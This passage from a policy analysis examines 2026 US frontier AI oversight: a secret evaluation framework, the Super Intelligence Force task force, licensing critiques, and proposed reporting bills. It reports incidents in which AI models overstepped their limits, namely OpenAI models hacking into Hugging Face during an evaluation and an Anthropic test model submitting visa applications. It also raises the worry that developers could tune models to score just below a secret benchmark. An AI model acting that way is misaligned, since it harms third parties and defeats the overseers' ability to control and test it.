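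Critics mostly objected to the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" and criticized "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A coalition letter of 9 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged Trump to release the framework. The White House had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It still had not by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

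The NSA has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If it published its tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the agency most. That reason does not apply to the confidentiality rules or the criteria for trusted partners. A utility that wants early access cannot find out how to qualify, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the criteria.

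### The task force under Jay Clayton

In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its other leaders are Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. Part of its job is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

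The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is responsible for building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. This is the closest the Trump administration has come to Biden's reporting requirement, although it covers incidents, not training runs. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

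The leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of such incidents would "not be tolerated". It is unclear what the leaders could do about a late report. According to the White House, participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton said the work built on an accord that AI executives had signed in September. Trump has called that accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

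The accord appears to be the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) described it as a step towards self-regulation and mostly welcomed it. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, also argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work, but only if companies collaborate with the government and others.

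In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described concerns that the arrangement could compromise its independence. If the same office receives the test results and negotiates the release, outsiders will find it harder to tell technical judgments from political ones.

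### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accuses Trump of creating "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without authority from Congress. It argues that the administration now determines what standards new models must meet, who gets them early, and when companies may release them.

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, another developer, evidently OpenAI, announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release, which it called a "short-term step". It released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July. No one had ordered OpenAI to wait, but the government had just shut down a competitor's product. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration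 was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

The administration responds that the framework is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Trump wrote in it that the country refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". An official said the White House was consulting many companies besides the three largest developers.

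This is correct as a description of the order. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule, and section 3 gives officials no power to reject a model. But the critics are describing how the government behaves, and for 18 days Anthropic needed a license to serve foreign users. Commerce was using export law, so the disclaimer did not prevent this.

The charge is weaker for the period since then. The June letter responded to a reported security flaw, not to a refusal to cooperate, and there is no public case of the government blocking a model because its developer stayed out of the framework. Ropes & Gray expected a gentler process, in which companies join because their competitors have joined and others come to judge them by whether they participate. That seems to describe the situation by autumn. But a formal licensing law would normally give companies published criteria, a deadline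 for the decision and a right to appeal. If informal pressure has the same effect, they bear much of the burden of a license without those protections.

### Compelled reports and voluntary access compared

| | Reporting under the 2023 order and 2024 proposal | Access under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or a large computing cluster | Score on a classified cyber benchmark |
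| Timing | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Content | Written answers about training, security, weights and red-team tests | Use of the model itself |
| Legal force | Fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both | No duty and no penalty |
| Confidentiality | Protected by statute, with criminal penalties for officials who leak | Terms in an unpublished framework |
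| After a failure | Past answers on file, and a power to demand more | Any test results the government kept |

The order's trigger, a capability test, can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a count of operations would miss. But developers can calculate the number of operations before training, while they can't know in advance how a model will score on a secret benchmark. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify under the order's text, although the framework's vaguer reference to "national security risks" might include it. The 2026 order does not require anyone to report a computing cluster.

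The 2024 proposal and the 2026 order would have given the government information at different times about the proposal's hypothetical company, which finished its run on 30 August and released the model on 20 September. Under the proposal's quarterly rule, BIS would have heard about the run months before it started, giving it more time to prepare, but would have received the test results two months after release. Under the 2026 order, officials might know nothing until the model was nearly finished, but they could test it for problems before customers used it. They would have 21 days between the end of training and the planned release, or the full 30 if the company waited until 29 September.

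Access to a model lets officials run tests that its developer never thought of or preferred not to run. This fixes one of the main weaknesses of the 2024 proposal, under which BIS had no routine way to check a company's answers. However, officials learn little from testing a model about where its weights are stored, who could steal them or what the company plans to train next. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that companies in the framework may be asked about architecture, training data and red-team results, but they can decline to answer.

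Voluntary access and compulsory reporting can work together. Before Biden's reporting requirement ended in January 2025, NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release.

The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary access could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. So far the largest developers have cooperated. Google, for example, said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something to hide or is in a hurry, which is also when access matters most. Such a company could also give a misleading answer to a compulsory questionnaire, but it would then risk prosecution.

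BIS kept its 2024 survey questions secret but published its proposed rule that September, so outsiders could criticise it. Nobody outside the chosen companies has had that chance with the 2026 framework. The companies' confidentiality protections now depend on terms they negotiate. A model is also more valuable to a spy than a written report about it. Like Representative Mace in 2024, the Congressional Research Service has raised concerns about concentrating sensitive information in federal systems. The access logs should help investigators trace a leak.

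A real failure came to light within weeks, when OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents. The OpenAI incident happened during a model evaluation, so a review in the weeks before release could easily have come too late to prevent it.

The 2024 proposal would not have required OpenAI to report the incident either, but BIS would have had the company's earlier answers and could have demanded more. Officials under the 2026 order would have their own test results if the company had already submitted the model and the nondisclosure terms allowed investigators to use them. Neither system required a developer to preserve its logs.

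Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. In a letter of 30 July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued that such incidents show existing safeguards may not be enough.

### Proposals to make reporting mandatory

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the closest to the old reporting requirement. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. They took it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

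The bill would require transparency documents, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious safety incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum analysis, describes the bill's tiers. Any developer that trains a model above a compute threshold would have to provide transparency and incident reports from the day it crossed that threshold, even if it had no revenue. A separate spending test would put well-funded laboratories with few sales into the heavier tiers. The top tier would contain about five companies.

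The bill would restore compute as a reporting trigger and require incident reports, which BIS's proposal did not. It would also settle the argument over section 705, because Congress itself would impose the duty to report. But that duty would start only when a developer crossed the threshold, so the government would get less warning than under BIS's proposal, which covered planned runs.

In late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is no sign of a floor vote on the FRONTIER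 Act since then. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Two other bills address some of the same issues. In June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write Commerce's AI testing centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but it would not create a reporting requirement. In the Senate, Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* proposes improving how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents. It went to committee in July and has also shown no sign of progress.

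States have passed their own frontier AI safety laws. In September, the lead sponsors of three of these laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

OpenAI has proposed going further than the 2026 order by making evaluation by the Commerce centre compulsory before release, though its plan is not yet a bill. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which sets out the plan, argues that the government has expertise and classified intelligence that no company can match. But the centre could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the requirement would then be only as strong as the centre's staffing. An understaffed centre would miss deadlines, and the compulsory test would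 only delay release briefly.

The newest proposal would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, a kind of information that BIS did not list in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation published it on 26 October, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. If models do a growing share of the research, a developer's next model could improve faster than its chip purchases or past training runs would suggest, and neither a compute threshold nor a test just before release would give officials much warning. Companies would probably resist, because the disclosures would describe their research methods. There is no bill for the plan yet. When it was published, Clayton's task force was deciding how the government should deal with developers. The task force could adopt parts of the plan as a voluntary request,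 but it would need a statute such as section 705 or a new law to compel disclosure.
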